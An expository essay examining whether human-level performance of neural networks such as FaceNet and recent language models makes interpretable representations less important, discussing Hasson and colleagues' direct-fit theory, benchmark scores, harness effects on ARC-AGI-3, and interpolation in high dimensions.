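# Does Human-Level Performance Make Interpretable Representations Less Important?

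## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. By the late 2010s they recognised faces, handled language and played complex games at or near the level of people. In *Direct-fit to nature* (*Neuron*, 2020), Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein argued that researchers who study the mind could learn from this success. The engineers who built the networks had given up the tightly controlled experiments and simple, interpretable models that psychologists and neuroscientists prize. They instead adjusted millions of numbers to fit millions of examples and judged the result by its performance. Simple models of the same abilities generally could not match these networks.

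Hasson and colleagues concluded that their field had judged its models by the wrong standard. They suspect that brains, like neural networks, work by direct fit, their term for fitting dense real-world data without modelling the rules behind it. If so, the search for a few meaningful variables inside a brain or a network "may never yield the kind of understanding we seek".

### From a photograph to 128 numbers

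A neural network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve $g$:

$$a = g(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A weight is thus an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. (The constant $b$ is adjustable too.)

Hasson and colleagues use FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015, as a worked example. It takes a colour photograph of 220 by 220 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 145,200 numbers in total. It passes these through 22 layers with 140 million weights in all and outputs 128 numbers.

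Before training, those 128 numbers mean nothing. Training is the process that adjusts the weights, and it needs an objective, a formula that measures how far the output falls short. FaceNet's objective compares photographs three at a time: two of the same person, $p$ and $q$, and one of somebody else, $r$. If $f$ stands for the whole network, the aim is

$$\|f(p) - f(q)\|^2 + m < \|f(p) - f(r)\|^2$$

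Two photographs of one person should lie closer together than either does to a stranger's photograph, by at least a margin $m$. When a trio fails this test, training shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the shortfall. FaceNet was trained this way on 200 million photographs of 8 million people. After training, photographs of the same person lie near each other whatever the lighting or angle.

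A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input. FaceNet's 128 numbers are a kind of representation called an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Inputs that the network treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. Nobody assigned the seventeenth number to the width of the nose, and it probably doesn't stand for any single property like that. Hasson and colleagues explain that networks like this one spread each property of the world over many units, and that each unit helps to encode many properties. Features are the properties of an input that parts of a network respond to, and researchers therefore look for them in directions as well as in single units. A direction is a particular weighted mix of all the numbers in a layer.

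### Three things people mean by interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can correctly say what a model's internal parts represent and how they produce its output. People use the word in at least three senses, and all three appear in the *Neuron* article.

One is a model simple enough to follow from start to finish. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalled a study from the late 1970s of why criminal trials in Colorado took so long. He fitted a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about each case, and showed it to an audience of the state's judges. One branch separated off a District N, where delays were longer. On his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had always known those people were dragging their feet. The judges could follow the model at a glance, which is what an interpretable-by-design model offers. (They could also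 read into it more than it contained. The tree showed that District N was slow and gave no evidence about feet.)

People also call a network interpretable when they can name some of its internal features. For example, a face network may be too large to follow but still contain a direction that tracks whether the mouth is open. This kind of interpretability is partial, because it can hold for one layer but not the next, and a researcher can correctly name a hundred features without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

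The remaining meaning is knowledge of how the model came about: its architecture, learning rule, objective and training data. Hasson and colleagues rely heavily on this meaning. They argue that networks are "glass boxes" because engineers specify all of these things and can access every weight. In their view, people call networks black boxes only because they insist on finding human-readable rules inside.

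That reply changes the subject somewhat, because a model is opaque when nobody can follow its computation, even if anyone with access can read its weights. Knowing how a network was built and trained does explain why photographs of one person cluster together, and it lets us predict that the same network trained only on Western faces will do badly on East Asian ones. But an investigator can't use that knowledge to work out why the system matched two particular photographs of different people. Much of the dispute depends on which of these questions someone wants answered.

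### Information that is present and information that the network uses

Researchers have two basic tools for finding nameable features in an opaque model. One is the probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from the model's internal activity. Suppose she wants to know whether a face network encodes glasses. She runs ten thousand photographs through it, records the activity $h$ of one layer for each, and labels each photograph "glasses" or "no glasses". She then fits a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ that is positive for glasses and negative otherwise, and tests it on photographs she held back. If it classifies those well above chance, the layer contains information about glasses that a weighted sum can extract.

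A probe that can detect glasses from a layer's activations doesn't show that the network uses that information. The probe has its own weights, fitted to labels that weren't used to train the network. The layer may also retain information from the photograph that later layers ignore. And wearing glasses correlates with other traits, such as age, so the probe may be detecting one of those instead.

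To find out about use, the researcher has to intervene: change the internal activity and see whether the output changes. She could delete the glasses direction. With $w$ scaled to length one, she replaces $h$ by

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

and lets the remaining layers run on $h'$. If the network now matches faces differently, and deleting a random direction has no such effect, then something along that direction was contributing to the output. Interventions have their own pitfalls. A null result may mean only that the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. A positive one may reflect damage to some other feature whose direction overlaps with $w$, or activity so odd that no real photograph would produce it. Still, an intervention bears on cause and a probe doesn't.

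Both tools require the researcher to think of the property first. In later work on language models, researchers have tried to get around this limit with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a large set of candidate features from the model's activity.

Hasson and colleagues take the caution about probes further. They argue that when a network contains something that looks like a rule, the rule probably comes from the training data as a by-product of fitting, and the network does not "use" it to handle cases beyond its examples. This seems right as a warning about probes, but as a general statement about networks it is a conjecture. A network can use a rule that came from its training data, and interventions can test whether a particular network does.

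### Prediction against explanation in statistics and psychology

Hasson and colleagues cite Breiman and two later works for the view that interpretability and predictive power are often at odds. The three works support this view to different degrees.

Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the larger one, by his estimate 98% of the profession, assume a formula for how nature produced the data and then estimate its coefficients. The others treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new cases. Breiman sided with the smaller group. To support his position, he compared a single decision tree with a random forest, a large collection of randomly varied trees that vote on the answer. The forest made fewer errors on all ten data sets he used, though the margin varied. Its error rate was 3.4% against the tree's 12.4% at recognising letters, 2.9%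 against 5.9% on breast cancer, and 24.2% against 25.3% on diabetes. For interpretability, he gave trees an A+ and forests an F. The comparison shows that one interpretable method was less accurate than one uninterpretable method, but not whether a better interpretable model could have matched the forest.

Breiman's most instructive case concerns 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables recorded for each. Predicting survival for everybody gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a weighted sum that doctors are used to reading, reduced this to 17.4%, and its coefficients indicated that variables 7 and 11 mattered most. But a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, which is worse than predicting survival for everybody. The random forest's error rate was 12.3%. To see which variables it depended on, Breiman scrambled one at a time in the held-back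 cases and counted the extra errors, which amounts to an intervention on the inputs. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%. The two carried nearly the same information, so adding one to a model that already included the other made little difference. The sample is small (the gap between forest and regression is about eight patients), but the case shows that a readable model can still mislead its readers about which variables matter.

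Breiman still cared how things work, however. He advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why, and he described the goal as "accurate information" rather than interpretability.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gave the distinction a more exact form. Explanatory modelling tests a causal theory; predictive modelling forecasts new cases. For a model $\hat f$ estimated from a sample, the expected squared error on a new case splits into three parts:

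$$\text{expected error} = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f)$$

The first term is noise that no model can remove. The second, bias, is the error from having the wrong formula, and the last is the error from estimating the formula on a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain an outcome tries above all to remove the bias, while someone who wants to predict it cares only about the total error. Suppose twenty weak causes produce an outcome and the sample is small. A formula with all twenty is correct, but its estimated coefficients will be unreliable, so a formula that leaves out half the causes may predict better.

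Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) applied the argument to psychology, complaining that researchers there seldom test their models on new people. In their example, a model is fitted to data from 50 participants using 20 predictors, each only weakly related to the outcome. On average, the fitted model appears to account for 45% of the variation, but the true figure is 7%, and the fitted model accounts for 2% in new data. Yarkoni and Westfall also raised the possibility, more important for Hasson and colleagues, that human behaviour is too complex for any model people can understand to approximate it well. They still expected that focusing on prediction for a time would improve explanation in the long run.

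The earlier work gives good grounds for treating prediction and explanation as different goals, but much weaker grounds for expecting a huge opaque model to predict best. In the twenty-causes case, the wrong model predicts better because it is *simpler* than the truth. Yarkoni and Westfall also describe an implausible model that predicts better than one that is more accurate about the mechanism but more complex. Face-recognition networks, by contrast, are over-parameterised, meaning that they have enough adjustable weights to fit their training data exactly. The older statistics predicts that such models will make poor predictions on new data, so Hasson and colleagues need their own argument about dense data.

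### Three claims under one heading

"Interpretable representations matter less than we thought" can mean three things. The performance claim is that a system can perform as well as people do without anyone being able to interpret it. The reliance claim is that people may rely on such a system without interpreting it. The explanation claim is that scientists can explain a mind without finding readable features or rules inside it. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

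Test scores are direct evidence about the modest form of the performance claim. Testing the stronger form, that interpretability reduces performance, also requires a comparison with good interpretable models. Test scores bear on reliance only when future cases closely resemble past ones, a condition the statistician David Cox described in a reply printed with Breiman's article. Cox reluctantly conceded that a purely empirical black box may be best in such cases, probably including real-time flood forecasting. But people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those in which the data were collected. Cox's examples were the course of the British epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, and the effect on American cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by 10%. He thought such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.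 A network could therefore match people on every available test and still be unreliable once conditions change.

It can also be reasonable to rely on a method that offers no explanation. Bradley Efron, another respondent, observed that the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly. But Peter Gregory of the Stanford Medical School, he added, hoped both to make predictions from his hepatitis study and to better understand the medical basis of the disease.

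The explanation claim is the least directly tied to performance scores. Hasson and colleagues support it by comparison with evolution. Biologists explain organisms by variation, inheritance and selection, and they don't consider the theory a failure just because it gives no tidy design principle for each animal. An account of the brain in terms of architecture, learning rule and objective might succeed in the same way, even if every network built on those lines were too erratic for a hospital to use, or if some tasks turned out to need a readable model.

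But matching human performance cannot establish that account by itself. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions that had about the same error but described the data differently. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice warns that machine learning models used in science can predict equally well yet suggest conflicting explanations. A network and a brain can likewise perform equally well and differ internally.

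## Human-level scores in face recognition, language and games

Hasson and colleagues opened their argument with a list of tasks on which networks had reached human-level performance. The first was DeepFace, Facebook's face-recognition system. In *DeepFace* (2014), Taigman, Yang and colleagues tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of 13,323 web photographs of 5,749 celebrities. The system had to decide whether the two photographs in each of 6,000 pairs showed the same person. DeepFace judged 97.35% of the pairs correctly, and people who saw cropped photographs judged 97.53% correctly. That is roughly 159 errors against 148, a gap smaller than the standard error of DeepFace's score (0.25 percentage points).

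But DeepFace is an awkward example for Hasson and colleagues because it includes an explicit model of the human head. Before the network receives a photograph, a separate program locates 67 landmarks on the face and fits them to an average head shape taken from 3D scans. It then warps the picture so that the face looks straight ahead. When Taigman and colleagues aligned the faces in only two dimensions, accuracy fell to 94.3%, and with no alignment it was 87.9%. The warping and a simple conventional classifier reached 91.4% without a deep network. So a good part of the near-human score came from knowledge about heads that people built into the system.

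A year later, in *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) dropped the 3D model. They cropped each photograph tightly around the face and left the rest to the network. FaceNet scored 99.63% on the same collection, or about 22 errors in 6,000 pairs, and five of those pairs were mislabelled in the collection. This is better evidence for the performance claim than DeepFace, because the engineers removed the part of the system that a person could most easily follow and the score still rose well above the human figure.

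This doesn't show that the 3D model had limited DeepFace's accuracy, because FaceNet also learned from far more data, 100 to 200 million photographs against 4.4 million. Schroff and colleagues also noticed that a simple alignment step could still improve their results slightly, though they weren't sure it was worth the extra complexity.

### Searching ten million faces

Hasson and colleagues describe FaceNet's performance on new faces as "superhuman, nearly perfect generalization". Its results on celebrity photographs support that description better than its results on a harder test in the same paper.

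FaceNet declares a match when the distance between two embeddings falls below a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but rejects more pairs of photographs that show the same person. Schroff and colleagues tested the network on about a million photographs of people who did not appear in the training data, and set the threshold to accept one in a thousand pairs that showed different people. The same network that had scored 99.63% on the celebrities accepted 87.9% of the pairs that showed the same person. On one part of this test set, it accepted 86.4% of such pairs when the photographs had 65,536 pixels and 37.8% when they had 1,600. Schroff and colleagues give no human score for these photographs, so the test doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse.

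A threshold that passes one stranger in a thousand may be good enough for sorting holiday pictures, but it would be useless for searching a large database. Suppose that police compare one photograph with ten million faces, using a much stricter system that wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in a million. The expected number of false matches is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

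Each search therefore falsely matches about ten innocent people on average, whether or not the person being sought is in the database. If the comparisons are independent, only about one search in 22,000 produces no false matches ($e^{-10}$). At FaceNet's false-match rate of one in a thousand, each search would produce ten thousand false matches on average.

A test with 6,000 pairs is far too small to measure error rates like these. A system that made no mistakes on 6,000 pairs of strangers could still have a false-match rate as high as one in 2,000, at 95% confidence. The average can also hide much higher error rates for some groups of people.

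Somebody then has to sort through the candidates, and people vary widely in how well they do this. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* includes a test modelled on the work of passport officers, who use face-recognition software to screen for identity fraud. Students scored 46%, forensic face examiners 69%, and seven "super-recognisers", who are unusually good with faces by nature, 76%. On a difficult test with pairs of photographs, the same groups scored 82%, 90% and 97%. With so few super-recognisers, the difference between them and the examiners was not statistically significant on either test. A program that scored 90% on the pairs could truthfully be called superhuman compared with the students, human-level compared with the examiners, or subhuman compared with the super-recognisers.

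In direct comparisons with machines, the result has depended on which people were tested. Phillips and colleagues (2018) gave the same hard pairs of photographs of faces to algorithms, forensic examiners and students. The oldest algorithm, from 2015, did about as well as the students, and the best of the newer ones scored within the examiners' range.

Even people with similar accuracy can work differently. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared the two groups' judgments on a seven-point scale from "different" to "same". Both groups were more accurate than the general population, but the examiners used the whole scale and agreed more with one another, while the super-recognisers' answers clustered at the high-confidence ends of the scale.

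### Language models after GPT-2

Language was the weakest item on the 2020 list. Hasson and colleagues used the example of GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI trained on 8 million documents to predict the next word. In their introduction they list language processing among the tasks with human-level results, but in their fuller description of GPT-2 they say only that it was "approaching human performance in some cases". The tasks included answering questions, summarising, translating and guessing the last word of a long sentence. They also noted that GPT-2 could use only the preceding words, whereas a person can draw on sight, action, other people and years of memory.

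Language models have since gone far beyond that. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory. On a problem like this, the model is being compared with everyone who had tried and failed to solve it. Yet the same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that ARC Prize designed to be easy for ordinary people, so a single level of ability, such as "human-level", doesn't describe such a system very well.

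### Games with and without practice

Games gave the performance claim some of its clearest early support because they usually have an obvious winner. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules alone, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and beat the leading programs in all three. Hasson and colleagues instead cited Jaderberg and colleagues (2019), whose agents learned capture the flag in the video game *Quake III* from the images on the screen and won more often than strong human players. Nobody gave either system a readable theory of good play. However, both had practiced an enormous amount at the games researchers tested them on, and people later found ways to defeat even superhuman Go programs.

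*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and most are private so that developers can't train a model on them.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, it earns about

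$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would earn 1%. Later levels count for more, and levels that the model doesn't finish count as zero.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the program that connects a model to the game. The harness passes on each new picture of the grid and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still use. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves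 the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support it, though OpenAI has an obvious interest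 in the higher score.

Both figures are valid, but the Standard figure is better for comparing models, and the Provider Adapter figure is closer to how customers would use this one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage mistakenly mixed the two. It compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played with the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in a short time.

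ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this means at least two people solved each game, typically out of about ten who tried. On the 25 public games, its table lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two out of fourteen solved another.

The baseline $h$ is the median number of actions among the players who completed the level. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum writer momom2 objected to this and called the headline contrast between people and machines "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result it wanted. That seems too harsh, because ARC Prize publishes the rule and chose it to find out whether a model can learn what a person can learn. Some of the people who failed may also have simply moved on. They had about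 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each one they solved, and the median unsuccessful attempt lasted under six minutes. But momom2 is right that the baseline describes successful players, not the average participant. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Whether Astra reached human level therefore depends on which humans it is compared with, as well as on the harness. With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7%, well short of the successful players but probably better than the average tester, since ARC Prize made the private set it was tested on harder than the public one. With the Provider Adapter, it beat the successful players too, and at maximum effort it needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

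### What a score leaves unexplained

FaceNet and Astra both passed a demanding human benchmark, though nobody gave FaceNet readable features or gave Astra a readable set of rules for games it had never played. These results are enough to establish the modest form of the performance claim, that interpretable design was not necessary for these scores. None of these tests included a serious attempt to match the scores with a readable system.

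Astra produced some readable rules of its own. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded objects, coordinates, game mechanics and unfinished plans in a compact notation that it made up as it went along. One note listed which coloured parts of a mechanism to extend or shorten, and in what order. In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra wrote a program to solve a maze game, then added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

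A network that performs well can have uninterpretable weights and still write down rules that a person can follow. But these notes don't show how the network arrived at the rules, and we could only find out whether the notes caused its next move by changing or removing them.

The score can't settle the matter either, because very different kinds of learning can produce the same score. The earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation kept the test puzzles private to prevent memorisation, but it now believes that the newest models got around this, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After enough of this training, few of the private puzzles are new to the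 model. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly took the number 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta. ARC's files use those codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC.

The quotation suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much this raised its score. Hasson and colleagues could reasonably reply that dense coverage of the possible puzzles is how a direct-fit model is supposed to succeed. For users, though, it matters whether the model has learned to work out unfamiliar rules. If it has, it should cope when the puzzles change, but if it relies on dense coverage, it may fail once they fall outside the examples.

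For this reason, the ARC Prize Foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, which makes Astra's result harder to attribute to familiarity. Still, every game has fixed mechanics and a definite goal, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that success in these games carries over to open-ended real-world problems.

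## The theory that dense data makes explicit rules unnecessary

A developer who trains a model on millions of invented puzzles is counting on the next puzzle being similar to one of them. Hasson and colleagues think that brains rely on much the same thing. They need to explain why this works, because statistics textbooks warn against models with more parameters than the data can determine.

### Four ways to fit a curve

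Suppose that twenty noisy measurements lie near a parabola, $y = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x + \theta_2 x^2$. A straight line underfits them because it can't bend. A parabola is the ideal fit because it has the same form as the rule that produced the data, so it also predicts measurements far to the left and right of these twenty. A curve with hundreds of adjustable numbers can pass through all twenty points, noise included, and swing wildly between them. Hasson and colleagues call this "explosive overfit", and it is the standard warning in textbooks.

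The fourth case, a direct-fit model, also has far more weights than the parabola needs, but its curve stays smooth between the points. Given enough points, it can predict new ones in the same range about as well as the parabola does without containing the formula for a parabola, but its predictions outside that range are useless.

The benefit of more data is easy to calculate for the crudest kind of interpolation, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. If the points are noise-free and a distance $h$ apart, and the curve's second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size, then the error between two neighbours is at most

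$$\frac{h^2}{8}\,M$$

For a sine wave, $M = 1$. The error is at most 0.125 when the points are one unit apart, and at most one eight-millionth when they are a thousandth of a unit apart. Whoever draws the lines needs only a curve that bends gently and a known point on each side. She doesn't need to know that the curve is a sine wave. The bound doesn't apply beyond the last point.

Hasson and colleagues use this contrast to criticise laboratory psychology. An experimenter who tests people under a few artificial conditions has to find the underlying rule before she can predict anything about everyday life, while a learner who has already sampled everyday life densely needs such a rule much less.

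### The sine-wave simulation

To demonstrate the idea, Hasson and colleagues trained a small network to predict $y$ from $x$. It had one input, three hidden layers of 300 units and one output, so the number of weights was

$$1 \times 300 + 300 \times 300 + 300 \times 300 + 300 \times 1 = 180{,}600$$

They trained the network on 10,000 noisy examples of a sine function between $x = -5$ and $x = 5$. The network had 18 weights per example to fit a curve that they count as having a single free parameter. They then tested it on 10,000 new points between $-15$ and $15$. Its predictions followed the sine function closely between $-5$ and $5$ but failed to continue the wave outside that range.

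This failure is inevitable if the units use the popular curve $g(z) = \max(0, z)$. The network's output then consists of straight segments, and beyond the last bend it is one straight line, so no amount of training will make it continue a wave forever. A designer could choose wave-shaped curves for the units, but she would then be supplying part of the rule herself.

The same thing happened with data that changes over time. A second network, of a type designed for sequences, received one second of a sine wave and had to predict what came next. It was trained on waves with frequencies from 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second, except for exactly 3 and 4. It worked for the missing 3 and 4 but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

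Hasson and colleagues then tested the first network's design on a different curve. The new curve followed the sine function only between $-5$ and $5$, and a random walk generated the rest, out to $-15$ and $15$. A network of that design, trained on 30,000 examples from the whole range, predicted 30,000 new points accurately. The sine formula, which had previously outperformed that design, was now wrong over most of the range.

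This is a fair illustration of when each kind of model does well, but each half favours one model, because the formula is exactly right in the first half and wrong in the second. The random walk also has more structure than the word "arbitrary" suggests, since its small steps keep each point near its neighbours. If the $y$ values had been shuffled, the network could at best have memorised them.

A more serious limitation is that $x$ is a single number. Ten thousand points cover an interval of length 10 at a thousand points per unit. Covering a square of that width just as finely takes 100 million points, and a cube takes a trillion. A colour photograph given to FaceNet contains 145,200 numbers, so the simulation doesn't show whether anyone could ever sample photographs this densely.

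### FaceNet and the five conditions

Hasson and colleagues set five conditions for direct fit. The world must have structure, the training data must sample it densely and widely, the network must have enough capacity for a high-dimensional encoding, it must have the right objective, and training must include regularisation. Regularisation is anything in training that discourages erratic solutions. A common method adds a penalty such as $\lambda \sum w^2$ to the objective, which favours small weights and usually gives smoother curves.

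For the first condition, they cite a 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A network trained on images with randomly shuffled labels learned nearly all of them, then failed completely on new images. With the correct labels, the same network also learned nearly all the training images, but it could label new ones too. The architecture, learning rule and objective were identical, so the difference came from the data. Faces suit direct fit because people keep roughly the same one for years, and FaceNet would have much less to learn from if faces changed often.

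The objective tells the network which similarities matter. A person could divide 10,000 photographs into two groups in $2^{10{,}000}$ ways, and hardly any of these would be useful. FaceNet's objective picks out identity. The first section gave the condition that each trio of photographs should satisfy, where $p$ and $q$ show one person and $r$ shows somebody else. Schroff and colleagues turned it into a quantity for training to reduce, called the triplet loss:

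$$L = \sum \max\left(0,\ \|f(p)-f(q)\|^2 - \|f(p)-f(r)\|^2 + m\right)$$

They set the margin $m$ to 0.2 and scaled every embedding to length one. Suppose for simplicity that an embedding has two numbers instead of 128, and that an untrained network gives $f(p) = (1, 0)$, $f(q) = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $f(r) = (0.8, 0.6)$. The squared distance from $p$ to $q$ is $0.4^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.8$, and from $p$ to the stranger $r$ it is $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.4$. This trio adds $0.8 - 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$ to the loss. If training swaps the embeddings of $q$ and $r$, the sum becomes $0.4 - 0.8 + 0.2 = -0.2$. Because the sum is negative, the trio adds nothing to the loss and no longer affects the weights.

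Most trios soon reach that state, so the engineers have to search for difficult ones. Schroff and colleagues processed about 1,800 photographs at a time, with around 40 of each person they were comparing, and looked for photographs of strangers that lay too close. Picking the closest ones could ruin the training, because the network might give every photograph the same embedding. Both distances would then be zero, and every trio would have a loss of exactly 0.2, which is less than the 0.6 in the example. Schroff and colleagues avoided this by choosing strangers' photographs that were slightly farther away than the matching photograph but still within the margin. People therefore made careful decisions about what to fit and in which order, even if the fitting itself may be "mindless", as Hasson and colleagues say.

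FaceNet also allows a rough test of the need for dense data. Schroff and colleagues trained a smaller version of the network on different numbers of photographs and measured how many matching pairs it accepted.

| Training photographs | Matching pairs accepted |
|---|---|
| 2.6 million | 76.3% |
| 26 million | 85.1% |
| 52 million | 85.1% |
| 260 million | 86.2% |

The first tenfold increase cut the share of missed pairs from 23.7% to 14.9%, a reduction of 37%. (The paper's text gives 60%, which doesn't match its table.) The next tenfold increase cut it by only 7%. All versions trained for 700 hours, and larger sets may need longer, but these figures suggest that density has sharply diminishing returns.

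The evidence that a huge number of weights is necessary is weaker still. One version of FaceNet had 7.5 million weights, about a twentieth of the 140 million in the version that Hasson and colleagues describe, and was at least as accurate. The sine network had 18 weights per example, whereas the large FaceNet had fewer than one per photograph and the smaller one had about one weight for every 27 photographs. These counts don't establish that FaceNet was over-parameterised. Its success may owe more to its data and architecture than to spare weights.

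Two of the five conditions, a correct objective and effective regularisation, are also hard to check in advance, because the main evidence for either is that the trained model generalises. Hasson and colleagues do make some testable predictions. For example, they expect FaceNet to perform more like a person if it is trained on 5,000 identities and a few million photographs, which they consider closer to human experience.

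### Whether new inputs lie between old ones

On a line, it is obvious which points lie between others. In higher dimensions, the usual definition relies on the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_N x_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_N = 1$$

In two dimensions, the convex hull of a set of points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction inside the hull is interpolation, and one outside is extrapolation.

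By this definition, networks almost never interpolate, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They rely on a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For $d = 128$ this is $2^{57}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$, some 700 million times the size of FaceNet's training set. The theorem describes a limit, so the figure is only a rough guide. The underlying reason, according to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary. In a 128-dimensional ball, the outer 5% of the radius contains 99.9% of the volume.

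Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and randomly selected some of the 512 numbers in its embedding. With 10 numbers, 90% of the ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of about a million training images. With 20 numbers it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. They conclude that today's networks extrapolate and still perform well.

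That would seriously weaken the direct-fit theory if the convex hull captured what Hasson and colleagues mean by the interpolation zone, but FaceNet shows that it doesn't. All of FaceNet's embeddings have length one, and any weighted average of different vectors of length one has length less than one. A new embedding therefore can't lie inside the hull of the old ones unless it is identical to one of them. This would be true even if the training set included every person on Earth in every light and from every angle, though new photos would then not be far from the training data. Balestriero and colleagues themselves call for a better geometric definition.

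A year later, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied to them in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and tiny photographs into ten categories, then trained a second network to compress the 128 activations in their last hidden layer and reconstruct them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy. In that compressed space, almost all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

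Balestriero and colleagues had warned about conclusions of this kind. They showed that eight popular methods for reducing data to two dimensions fail to preserve a basic property of the corners of a high-dimensional cube, which is that no corner lies in the convex hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot has a partial answer. His networks classified the reconstructed activity as well as the original, so the compression can't have lost much that mattered for the task. But sorting images into ten categories is a small task, and *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification still requires significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space.

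His other result gives the theory more support. When he used 16 numbers, only about half the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare images inside and outside it. Closeness to a training image predicted a correct answer more reliably than being inside the hull did. An image just outside the hull usually got a correct answer, while an image inside it but far from any training image was more likely to get a wrong one.

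The geometric objection therefore doesn't refute direct fit if the interpolation zone means the region near the training examples. But this version leaves more to explain, because the relevant distances are those in the network's own embedding. Two photographs of one person in different light can be farther apart in pixels than photographs of two people in the same light. FaceNet can interpolate between faces because its earlier layers arrange them so that interpolation works. Saying that the network interpolates doesn't explain how those layers arrange the faces, and they might do it by computing features that a person could name.

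### Whether training can produce rules

Later work on over-parameterised models supports the distinction between explosive overfit and direct fit. In a pattern called double descent, the error on new data falls as a model gets more weights, climbs to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again as the model grows further. At the peak, few solutions fit the data, and the one that training finds may swing wildly between training examples. A larger model has many solutions that fit, and training tends to find a smoother one. But a smooth solution with a low error on new data could be either a patchwork of remembered cases or a compact rule.

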